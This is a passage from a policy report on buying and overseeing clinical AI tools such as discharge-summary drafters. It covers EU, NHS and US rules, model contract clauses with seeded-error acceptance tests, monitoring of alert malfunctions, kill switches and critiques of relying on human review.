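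The duties don't apply to a system already on the market before its start date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, a deadline also given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A private hospital that buys a diagnostic tool now could therefore use it for years without either article applying.

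The invented hospital's drafting tool may never count as high-risk, because it doesn't obviously fit the Act's list of stand-alone uses. The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component in July, excluding software intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency. The same amendment weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to support their learning.

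England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The organisation using the software must assess and manage the risks of using it. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells adopters to check that the developer has complied and not to adopt technology that fails the standards.

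The legal duty is weaker than this guidance suggests. Health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards, so they have to consider them but can sometimes depart from them. Parliament has made it possible to impose a stricter duty on both health bodies and IT suppliers, and NHS England expects to use that power when it revises the standards. Participants in 11 focus groups in 2025 said the standards didn't cover AI adequately and weren't enforced enough. The consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

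The documents are still useful to buyers. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to have a hazard log, which lists ways the software could harm patients and what reduces each risk. If the protection listed against wrong doses is "a doctor reviews the draft", the hospital can ask for evidence that doctors catch these errors.

### Duties in the US

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued two memos on AI in federal agencies, including the VA and its hospitals. One requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight, unless a senior official grants a waiver. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees that decision. The other memo covers purchases that agencies put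 out to tender from October 2025. It calls for contract terms that cover continued testing, notice of new AI features and ways to avoid dependence on one seller. Private hospitals don't have to follow either memo, but they can copy the terms.

US hospitals are about to lose a source of information about the predictive tools they use. Since January 2025, developers of certified electronic health records have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply, such as a sepsis alert. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health AI, explains that these attributes cover who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs. Developers have also had to manage each tool's risks.

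The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, abolished both requirements in October 2026. Most of its new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. A hospital that uses one of these tools should save the tool's source attributes before then.

ONC gave up many of the other cuts it had planned. It had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026). It removed only 14, Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC said when it proposed the cuts that it had no public evidence that this transparency had improved patient care, according to Healthcare Dive. But the requirement was then less than a year old, so there had been little time to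 collect any.

ONC also argued that clinicians rarely open the source attributes during care. That may well be true, but some commenters on the proposal replied that the main readers are a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require all 31 attributes in the purchase agreement, and again with every update. The requirement matters most for tools that are exempt from FDA device rules, because their sellers may not have to give this information to anyone else.

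### How contracts weakened oversight

In a 2009 commentary in *JAMA*, Ross Koppel and David Kreda described "hold harmless" clauses in health software contracts, which left sellers with almost no liability even if their products contributed to a patient's injury. The justification was that trained clinicians should notice and correct the software's mistakes. Having a clinician in that role therefore protected the seller legally, whether or not anyone had checked that clinicians could catch the mistakes. Koppel and Kreda didn't survey contracts, so their commentary doesn't show how common the clauses were.

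A clause like this allocates liability between the hospital and the seller. It generally can't stop a patient from suing, because the patient never signed the contract. *Governing Healthcare AI in the Real World* (2026), a review of research and policy, notes that newer liability models tend towards shared responsibility. In a contract, the seller could accept liability for software faults and false performance claims, and the hospital for failing to provide reviewers.

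Other clauses stopped hospitals from discussing faults. In 2015, Politico obtained 11 contracts with six large sellers of electronic health records and found that all but one contained clauses that could keep a lot of information about the product secret. If doctors at one hospital discovered that a screen cut off part of a dose, such a clause could prevent them from warning doctors elsewhere.

US law now restricts these clauses. Under the 21st Century Cures Act and its 2020 rules, developers of certified health software generally can't stop customers from discussing its usability, security or their experience of using it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of HTI-5, deals with five of the conditions that developers must meet, but not this one. The restriction doesn't cover companies that sell only uncertified products, and an AI scribe or scan reader may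 not need certification. Buyers of these tools should read the confidentiality terms closely.

There is little research on current AI contracts. TermScout, a company that rates contracts, found that 88% of AI sellers capped their own liability, according to figures published by Stanford Law School's CodeX centre in 2025. The figures weren't specific to health care. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed employees of US cities about buying AI and learned that cities acquire some tools without a formal tender, for instance as new features in software they already have. Nobody appears to have published a study of how hospitals' AI contracts deal with human review.

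### Requirements a buyer can include

The table turns common promises into terms that someone can check. Most rows are about the invented hospital's discharge summary tool, but the row on alerts is about tools such as sepsis warnings.

| Promise | Requirement | Proof | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors will catch the tool's mistakes | They catch at least 90% of important errors and wrongly reject no more than 5% of sound drafts | Seeded-error test on the installed system | No go-live, and the hospital withholds part of the fee |
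| The hospital can see how review is going | The software logs when the doctor opened the draft and the chart, every change, and the version sent | Staff export the logs and reconstruct ten reviews | The hospital withholds part of the fee until they can |
| The tool will stay as good as the one tested | 30 days' notice of updates, with time to retest | Release notes and a new test result | The hospital can refuse the update or suspend the tool without paying |
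| Alerts will be manageable | A maximum number per reviewer per shift, and a minimum sensitivity | Counts from the silent trial, then from live logs | The seller adjusts the tool at its own cost |
| Reviewers will have enough time | The hospital names the reviewers and pays for their time | The rota and timed reviews | The hospital sends fewer cases through the tool |
| Customers will hear about faults | The seller reports serious faults to every customer, and the hospital may publish those it finds | Confidentiality terms that exclude faults | The hospital can leave if the seller conceals one |
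| The hospital can leave | The seller returns all records in a usable format | A trial export before go-live | The hospital withholds the final payment |

Logs should record the AI's answer separately from the final decision, because the final decision alone doesn't show whether reviewers changed that answer. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Medicare's WISeR pilot approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The figures don't show whether the clinicians were right.

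**Retesting every update** could take a lot of doctors' time. The hospital's full test takes an hour from each of 20 doctors, so monthly updates would use 240 hours a year. The contract could require the full test only for changes that affect the drafts or the review screen, with a quick check for the rest. Some sellers build their tools on another company's language model and can't keep an old version running after that company retires it. These sellers can still agree to give notice and to charge nothing while the hospital suspends the tool.

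**A limit on alerts** also needs a minimum sensitivity, because software that never gave an alert would meet any limit. A buyer can choose a threshold that fits its reviewers' workload, as Duke's Sepsis Watch team did. The buyer can check both limits in its silent trial before putting them in the contract.

**The right to publish** can have exceptions. A hospital could agree to keep a security flaw quiet for a few weeks while the seller fixes it, since publishing it could help attackers. But it shouldn't agree to ask the seller's permission before warning others about a danger to patients.

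Exit terms may be worthless if the seller goes bankrupt, as one NHS trust's supplier did. A company with no staff can't export a hospital's records, so the hospital should collect them every month instead of waiting until the contract ends.

### Tying payment to the test

A seller has more reason to fix a confusing screen if it is still waiting for some of its money. The pass mark has to allow for luck, though. Suppose doctors pass if they catch at least 54 of 60 planted errors:

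| Share of errors the doctors really catch | Chance of passing the first time | Chance of passing within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3% | 6% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 95% | 97% | More than 99% |

If only one attempt is allowed, doctors who exactly meet the 90% requirement would fail about two times in five. Allowing one repeat is fairer to the seller and rarely lets a poor arrangement through, but unlimited repeats would eventually let almost anything pass. The calculation assumes the errors are independent and ignores the separate limit on wrong rejections, so the real chances will differ somewhat.

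If the hospital withholds 30% of the first year's fee, a seller whose tool leads doctors to catch 95% of errors has almost no risk of losing that money. If doctors catch 80%, the seller would lose an average of 28% of the fee.

### Which requirements have evidence behind them

The experiments with planted errors are good evidence that this kind of test can expose poor review. Nobody appears to have tested whether tying payment to the result improves review.

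The evidence for limiting alerts is indirect. Retiring irrelevant alerts lowered the override rate only slightly at one children's hospital, and Duke's 2020 paper reported no patient outcomes. No study has tested a contractual limit on alerts.

The main argument for paid review time is that a doctor can't do a four-minute check in 30 seconds. But time alone may not be enough, since participants in the heart-sound trial missed many errors even though they weren't rushed.

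The case for the terms on logs, updates, publishing faults and exit rests on reasoning alone. It is hard to see how a hospital could investigate missed errors without logs, or leave safely without its records, but no trial has compared hospitals with and without these terms. A buyer that uses them should record what happens, because even a few well-documented cases would help other buyers.

### Model clauses and a list of requirements

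The EU provides model contractual clauses that public buyers can attach to AI contracts. The 2025 version has a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn many of the AI Act's requirements, including those on human oversight and record-keeping, into contractual duties, so a buyer can have these protections before the law applies. But they leave out acceptance, payment and liability. The buyer has to add those terms, and without them a failed test may have no consequences.

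Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, propose a broader taxonomy for public buyers. It groups requirements under five headings:

- transparency and explanations
- human oversight and control
- users' competence and mental workload
- accountability and records
- predictable behaviour when the system changes

Under each heading, a buyer can write three types of clause. Mandatory requirements set the minimum, evaluation criteria help the buyer compare bids, and acceptance conditions specify how the buyer will verify the system before use, for example with a seeded-error test.

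The taxonomy covers several rows of the table above, including logs, approval of updates and the demands on reviewers. It does not cover payment, the right to publish faults, exit, or how many errors people catch. One example clause in the paper, for a case-handling system, requires that a person be able to override every recommendation and that the software log both the recommendation and the final decision. This clause would be met even if a caseworker accepted every recommendation within three seconds.

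Abbasi and colleagues themselves warn that oversight can be "technically present but practically unusable", for example when reviewers are under too much time pressure. They developed the taxonomy from published research and leave testing it to future work.

### Dividing responsibility for a failed test

A seller may fairly object that it can't guarantee a catch rate because it doesn't control the hospital's staffing. A hospital could buy a good tool, give its doctors 20 seconds per draft and then refuse to pay because the doctors missed errors. The contract therefore has to make each side responsible for what it controls, much as the AI Act and the English standards do.

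Logs can help show who needs to act. Suppose the doctors catch 25 of the 60 planted errors, as in the earlier example. The other 35 might divide like this:

| What happened | Errors missed | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor never opened the draft | 12 | The hospital |
| The chart or notes didn't appear | 5 | The seller, unless the hospital's network was at fault |
| The doctor had everything on screen and left the error in | 17 | Both |
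| The doctor corrected it after the software had sent the summary | 1 | Whoever set the timer |

Responsibility for the 17 is the hardest to assign. The hospital is responsible if four minutes is too short, and the seller is responsible if the screen hides the dose in a long list. Some errors may be so hard to spot that neither side is at fault. The two sides could argue about this for months, so it is simpler to let them make changes, repeat the test once and end the contract if the doctors fail again.

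### A clause for the discharge summaries

The invented hospital could use the following clause. Its numbers come from the earlier examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt it to local law.

> **Review of discharge summary drafts**
>
> 1. **Meaning.** An "Important Error" is a wrong or missing diagnosis, medicine, dose, allergy or follow-up plan. A "Sound Draft" contains no Important Error.
> 2. **Supplier's duties.** The Supplier must ensure that the System shows each draft beside the medication chart and the notes it draws on. The System must let the doctor correct, discard or hold back any draft. It must not send a summary until a doctor has signed it, except through an emergency bypass that it logs.
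> 3. **Hospital's duties.** The Hospital must assign each draft to a doctor who treated the patient during that stay. It must schedule at least four minutes of paid time per draft. It must not penalise a doctor for holding back a draft in good faith.
> 4. **Acceptance test.** Before go-live, the Hospital will give 300 drafts to at least 20 of its doctors, chosen at random. Sixty drafts will each contain one planted Important Error, and the other 240 will be Sound Drafts. The doctors pass if they correct or hold back at least 54 of the 60 and wrongly reject no more than 12 of the 240. The Supplier may not see the drafts before the test.
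> 5. **Payment.** The Hospital may withhold 30% of the first year's fee until the doctors pass.
> 6. **Failure.** If the doctors fail, the parties must examine the logs together. Within 60 days, each party must correct, at its own cost, any cause that falls under its duties. The Hospital will then repeat the test once, with new errors. If the doctors fail again, either party may end this contract, and the Supplier must refund fees for any period after it ends. The Hospital must pay the withheld fee if it broke clause 3 and the Supplier met clause 2.
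> 7. **Logs.** For each draft, the System must record its software version, the original text, when the doctor opened the draft and the chart, every change, and the version sent. The Hospital may export these logs at any time without charge.
> 8. **Updates.** The Supplier must give 30 days' written notice of any change that could affect the drafts, the review screen or the logs. The Hospital may repeat the test. Until the doctors pass, it may keep the earlier version or, if that is unavailable, suspend the System without paying. The Supplier may install an urgent security fix immediately if it tells the Hospital the same day.
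> 9. **Faults.** The Supplier must tell the Hospital within two working days if it learns, from any customer, of a fault that could cause an Important Error or hide one. Nothing in this contract prevents the Hospital or its staff from reporting or publishing a fault, including with screenshots that do not identify patients. The Hospital may delay publishing a security flaw for up to 30 days while the Supplier fixes it.
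> 10. **Exit.** The Supplier must give the Hospital, free of charge, a readable copy of all drafts and logs every month, and a final copy within 30 days after this contract ends.

Clause 3 binds the hospital too. If managers later cut review to one minute per draft, the hospital will be in breach, and the seller will have a good defence when something goes wrong. Some hospitals may hesitate to sign for that reason. But if a hospital won't commit in writing to four minutes per draft, its safety plan probably shouldn't assume that doctors will have that long.

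### Small buyers and fewer bids

A clinic with three doctors can't make a large software company rewrite its contract. Buying jointly gives small organisations more bargaining power and spreads the work of testing. If clinicians spend ten minutes checking each of the 240 sound drafts, preparing one test takes 40 hours, or four hours each if ten hospitals share the work. The hospitals would probably have to use invented patients, so no doctor would know the cases. A shared test would therefore be better for comparing tools than for approving one hospital's arrangements, which would still need a smaller local test.

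A joint buyer can also keep checking vendors after the purchase. The auditor general of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario collect independent security reports from all its scribe vendors every year, according to the Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. Few clinics could do that alone. But a joint purchase can also spread weak terms, as Ontario's approved list shows, so its members should ask to see the clauses and test results themselves.

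A clinic that has to buy alone can still sign for one year instead of five, so that it can leave a bad tool sooner even if the seller won't change any other term. It can also ask for log exports and the right to discuss faults, which should cost the seller little.

Strict terms may still drive some sellers away. If those sellers leave because they expect to fail the test, the buyer has lost little. But a small company with an excellent tool may not be able to wait months for 30% of its fee, and a large one may have enough other customers who ask for less. The NHS imaging networks had at least four bids each, so they could probably have lost one or two and still had a choice. A hospital with only two possible sellers has to be more careful about how strict it makes its terms.

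The hospital can find out by sending its draft clause to sellers before the tender and asking them to price each part separately. If sellers would charge nothing for log exports but 10% more because of the withheld fee, the panel could withhold less and keep the test.

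## Checking the review after go-live

A contract can let a hospital retest its reviewers or suspend a tool, but someone has to notice a problem first. Nothing alerts the hospital when a doctor stops opening the medication chart or a warning stops appearing. At one well-known hospital, warnings were missing for years before anyone noticed.

### Alerts that disappeared

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had an alert about amiodarone, a heart drug that can harm the thyroid. If a patient had taken it for a year without a recent thyroid test, the alert suggested one. In November 2009, the drug's code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, report that one of them found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration.

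The alert had faded slowly. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, and new patients weren't due a test for a year, so at first nothing seemed to change. The researchers then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts appeared. Altogether they investigated four faults:

| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
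| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added conditions about sex and smoking, apparently by accident | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Reminders of all kinds | A software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or similar drugs for heart disease | A separate drug database failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The same alert can appear several times for one patient, so these faults affected far fewer patients than alerts.

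Users quickly reported both faults that produced extra alerts. After the upgrade, for example, the software suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. Only the demonstration and the graphs revealed the missing alerts. Even then, the team struggled to find out what had happened to the lead test. Staff hadn't recorded the change in their log and the automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes.

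Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 senior doctors in charge of information systems at US healthcare organisations. All but two had experienced at least one such malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of a malfunction from users, but only six had found one by reviewing performance reports. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the survey can't show how common these malfunctions are.

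The Boston software was built in-house and its alerts were simple rules, but other systems have similar problems. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across organisations and record systems, often after upgrades or changes to codes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases, including false alerts and missing ones.

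The invented hospital can graph how many discharge summaries the tool drafts each day, and how many doctors open, reject and send. A sudden shift in these numbers would be easy to see, but a slow one like the amiodarone fault might not be. The hospital should also keep a few fictional patients in a test copy of the system and check, after every change to the system, that the draft, the chart and the warnings still appear.

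### How many hospitals keep checking

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

That goes further than the evidence, because a study may end soon after launch, or its authors may not think a monthly safety meeting is worth describing. Yesil also doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how it chose the studies. Still, a buyer looking for an arrangement to copy won't find one in these 12 studies.

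According to ONC, 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after installation, and 58% reported doing so for all or most. In another 18%, the respondent didn't know, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives 58.1% as the share of hospitals that monitored at all, apparently a misreading of the "all or most" figure.

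These percentages concern the models, and a hospital can monitor a model's accuracy without checking the people who review its output. They also leave out generative AI, which has spread quickly since. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than double the share in 2024. About a third used AI to write discharge summaries for patients.

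Hospitals that want to monitor their AI tools have little tested advice to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources that described monitoring methods in enough detail to include. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the methods in clinical practice.

### What each measure can miss

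The invented hospital could track five things, each of which can mislead it:

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | That doctors have stopped rejecting anything | It falls when the tool improves and when attention fades |
| Time per review | That reviews are too short for anyone to read the draft | An open draft may be on screen while the doctor takes a phone call |
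| Share of drafts accepted unedited | A sudden change after an update | Better drafts and careless doctors both raise it |
| Catch rate | How many planted errors doctors correct | Real errors may be of a kind that nobody planted |
| Downstream harm | Errors that hurt a patient | Reports arrive late, and staff may not connect them with the tool |

Average review times can hide a problem. An average of four minutes could mean that doctors spend seven and a half minutes on half the drafts and 30 seconds on the rest. The hospital should check how many reviews are very short, as well as the average.

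Published override rates aren't much use as a standard. Only four of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reported one, and the rates ranged from 12% to 38%. A high rate may also mean an alert is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes that changes in workflow, software or hospital policy can make an alert malfunction, which leads clinicians to override it.

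Harm is a poor early warning, even though it is what the hospital most wants to prevent. Suppose doctors miss six errors a day and one missed error in 100 leads to reported harm. The hospital would get about two reports a month, probably from different wards, and might blame each on the doctor who signed off. Patients and families are often the first to notice harm, but Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, points out that clinical AI is often largely invisible to them.

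Outcomes can also make a good prediction tool look bad. If staff treat a patient early because of a sepsis alert and the sepsis never develops, the alert will count as false. Andersen and colleagues warn that this can make a tool's measured performance fall while its real performance stays the same.

### Two reasons for a falling override rate

Suppose doctors at the invented hospital reject 9% of drafts in the first month and 5% six months later. The table gives two possible explanations, with figures per 1,000 drafts.

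| | First month | Later, if the tool has improved | Later, if attention has faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an important error | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 45 | 9 | 20 |
| Sound drafts wrongly rejected | 45 | 41 | 30 |
| Override rate | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 1 | 30 |

In one case the summaries have become five times safer, and in the other six times as many errors get through. Review times and unedited drafts may not be enough to tell the two cases apart, because doctors can reasonably spend less time on better drafts.

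The hospital also needs to know how often the tool makes errors and how many of them doctors catch. To measure the error rate, clinicians can keep checking random samples of unaltered drafts, as they did in the silent trial. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians also write a brief version of about one note in 20 before they read the AI's draft. This takes little extra work and is a good way to find omissions. The invented hospital would compare ten drafts a day, and if 5% of them contained an important error, that would be about 15 a month.

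For the second number, the hospital has to repeat its seeded-error test.

### Planting errors without harming anyone

The safest method is to use a separate copy of the system, as in the test before purchase, but doctors may read more carefully when they know they are being tested.

The alternative is to plant errors in the live queue. The software changes one item in a real draft summary and blocks that summary from leaving the hospital. When the doctor signs, a message shows the planted error and whether the doctor caught it. The software then restores the original text, and the doctor reviews and signs it as usual.

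This gives a more realistic result, but the block isn't the only thing that could go wrong. A doctor might read the wrong dose aloud to the patient before signing. The hospital can reduce the risk with a few rules:

- It plants errors only in the draft, never in the medication chart or the notes.
- It leaves out urgent summaries and any that could go through the emergency bypass.
- A named pharmacist has a list of the planted errors and removes any that a doctor hasn't dealt with by the end of the shift.
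- Staff test the block with a fictional patient before each round.

If doctors caught 90% of 240 planted errors a year, the block would have to stop the other 24. If it failed once in 1,000 times, one planted error would escape about every 40 years. If doctors caught only 41%, one would escape every seven years, but more than 2,000 of the tool's own errors would also get through each year.

The hospital should tell doctors that it plants errors, but not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to rank doctors, because even a good doctor can miss one by chance. If each doctor sees three planted errors a quarter, one who catches 90% on average has a 27% chance of missing at least one.

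### The precedent from airport security

Airports have used fake threats to test screeners during live screening for more than two decades. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener soon learns that the item was fake, and managers can see how many of these items each screener finds.

The method makes sense because people often miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

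It is less clear that fake threats help screeners find real ones, because airports don't know how many real weapons screeners miss. A high score shows that a screener can spot the pictures in the software's library. Somebody also has to collect the scores, and in 2016 the US Congress's audit office found that the Transportation Security Administration's data from these tests were incomplete.

Researchers have also planted test cases in live medical work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. This is another reason to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors in daily work than in the test before purchase.

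The invented hospital's tool already makes about 300 errors a month, so planting another twenty wouldn't make errors seem much more common. The planted errors could improve doctors' attention only by showing them what they missed. The main reason to plant them is to measure the catch rate.

### A rule for the discharge summaries

The hospital should decide in advance which results will make it act. Published research offers little help with this, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* says researchers still need to determine which measures should trigger action.

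The invented hospital plants 20 errors a month, four for each item in its claim, spread across doctors, wards and shifts. One month's result is too uncertain for most decisions. Doctors who really catch 90% would catch 16 or fewer in about one month out of eight. The hospital therefore adds up three months and follows this rule:

| Errors caught out of 60 | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| 54 or more | Continues as before |
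| 48 to 53 | Retrains doctors on the errors they missed, and checks whether the rota and the screen still allow a proper review |
| 37 to 47 | Restricts the tool, so that doctors write the sections where they missed most errors themselves |
| 36 or fewer | Switches the tool off until doctors pass a new test |

The last threshold depends on how well doctors do without the tool. Suppose that during the silent trial, 2% of the summaries doctors wrote themselves had an important error, which is four a day. If the tool makes ten errors a day and doctors catch 60% of them, four also get through, so the tool has made the summaries no safer. If *h* is the number of errors a day without the tool and *e* the number the tool makes, then:

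break-even catch rate = 1 − *h* ÷ *e*

If an update raised the tool's errors to 16 a day, the break-even rate would be 75%, and the hospital should switch the tool off at 45 catches or fewer. The hospital therefore has to keep sampling unaltered drafts to track the tool's error rate, as well as planting errors.

This table shows how often each result would occur, treating the errors as independent:

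| Share of errors doctors really catch | Continue | Retrain | Restrict | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 39% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 3% | 55% | 42% | Under 1% |
| 60% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 5% | 95% |

Doctors who exactly meet the requirement would have to retrain in about two of every five quarters. That is tolerable if retraining takes half an hour, but not if it takes a day. The rule almost never switches off a tool whose reviewers are doing well.

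Three months is too long to wait if review collapses, so the hospital should also suspend the tool if doctors catch 12 or fewer of the 20 errors in any month. Doctors who catch 90% of errors on average would score that badly by chance less than once in 2,000 months, while doctors who catch half on average would do so in 87% of months.

Some events call for suspension even if they happen only once, such as a draft that mixes up two patients, a chart that no longer appears, or a planted error that escapes. The hospital should break down its results by ward and type of patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group. With only five planted errors per ward each quarter, comparing wards would take at least a year's results.

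### Who can switch the tool off

A kill switch is a way to quickly shut down a system that seems to be causing harm. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that refineries and chemical plants already use standard emergency shutdown systems. Some health systems now design the switch before a tool launches, and Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health IT leaders explain why in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026). A blog post on Awesome Capital (2026) describes a similar approach at UCHealth, whose administrative AI agents have full logs, live dashboards and an immediate kill switch, and can't order treatment.

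Hospitals can also adjust how much a tool does without switching it off. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), WellSpan's AI phone assistant handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, and a person reviews every interaction before the assistant gets more autonomy. If each review took three minutes, that would be 7,000 hours a month, or full-time work for more than 40 people. A health system that put that much staff time into review would have good reason to test whether the reviewers catch errors.

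Someone also needs clear authority to use the switch. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, 2026) describes an 18-month AI programme at a hospital in Hebei, China, which had to suspend one of its uses of AI until it had settled who could authorise updates. It would have been better to settle this before launch.

At the invented hospital, any doctor should be able to stop using the tool for a patient without asking permission. A named senior clinician should be on call at all hours with the power to switch it off everywhere without the seller's agreement. Restarting it should require a second person and a new test. The manager whose budget depends on the tool's savings shouldn't make either decision alone.

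It makes sense for the tool to be easier to stop than to restart, because an unnecessary shutdown loses little time. If each check takes four minutes, the tool saves only 200 minutes a day, or ten minutes for each of 20 doctors.

If doctors have been checking each draft for only 30 seconds, however, a shutdown would add 900 minutes a day to their work, or 45 minutes each. They will therefore object most to losing the tool when they are checking its drafts least carefully. Managers who have booked patients into the time the tool saves will probably object too.

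### What staff do while it is off

Before go-live, the hospital should write down how it will work without the tool. Becker's Hospital Review's *Parkview Health launches AI-powered backup system for patient records* describes how Parkview planned for a different failure, with a separate, read-only copy of its patient records that clinicians can use when the main system is offline. Writing a discharge summary without the tool requires less than that, but doctors still need a current template, access to the chart and enough time to write.

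If the tool itself is faulty, doctors should also discard its unsigned drafts, since a hurried doctor might otherwise sign them. The summaries already sent are a bigger problem. If the tool made ten errors a day and doctors caught half of them for three months, about 450 faulty summaries went out. The hospital could first recheck the summaries of patients on insulin or blood thinners, for whom a wrong dose is especially dangerous, and phone the family doctor about any error it finds.

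The hospital can practise by switching the tool off for one planned day every few months. It might discover that the template still lists a closed ward, or that newer doctors have never written a summary from scratch. Clinicians can also check that day's summaries for errors to update the hospital's value for *h*.

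## Deciding when human review is the wrong safeguard

If reviewers fail a seeded-error test, the buyer can improve the review, narrow what the tool does, protect people in another way, or not buy the tool. Several researchers argue that buyers shouldn't rely on individual reviewers, but improving the review is tempting because the purchase can still go ahead.

### The case against relying on reviewers

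In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasised that staff could use their own discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

Green argues that people mostly can't do what human oversight policies expect of them. London police officers using live face recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also argues that the policies make bad software look safe and shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a face recognition match, their chief blamed a sloppy investigation, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

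Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with experiments showing that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. The role of the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows it helps | Only people |
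| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used where research shows it helps |

If officials trust an algorithm only because they expect staff to overrule it often, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the law professor Nicholson Price (2025) argues that clinicians are poorly prepared to make sure AI works safely for each patient. They often lack the time and training, and there may be no suitable clinician available. Price told Michigan Law that a tool doing an eye specialist's job loses its value if a specialist has to check every answer.

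For now, Price would give clinicians a clear, limited task and monitor how well they and the AI perform together. In the longer term, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, Price wants regulators to test AI with minimal supervision by clinicians, so that places with few experts can use it. Experts would then check random samples of its work.

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a *BMJ* article, criticizes human review for shifting responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, a doctor thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, but the AI flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's answer could lead to unnecessary treatment, while overruling it means extra paperwork and possibly a lawsuit if the AI was right. The argument implies that developers should do more to prove a tool is safe before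 it reaches the doctor.

In a June 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues add that AI can worsen existing inequalities on a large scale, and that a single reviewer may not notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

Even a pattern affecting one group can be hard for one person to see. Suppose the invented hospital's tool leaves the follow-up plan out of 6% of summaries for patients who need an interpreter and 2% of the rest. If one patient in ten needs an interpreter, a doctor who reviews 300 drafts will see about two omissions among the 30 drafts for those patients and five among the other 270, which is unlikely to look like a problem. Across 6,000 drafts, the difference would be clear, at 36 omissions out of 600 and 108 out of 5,400, but only if someone compared the groups.

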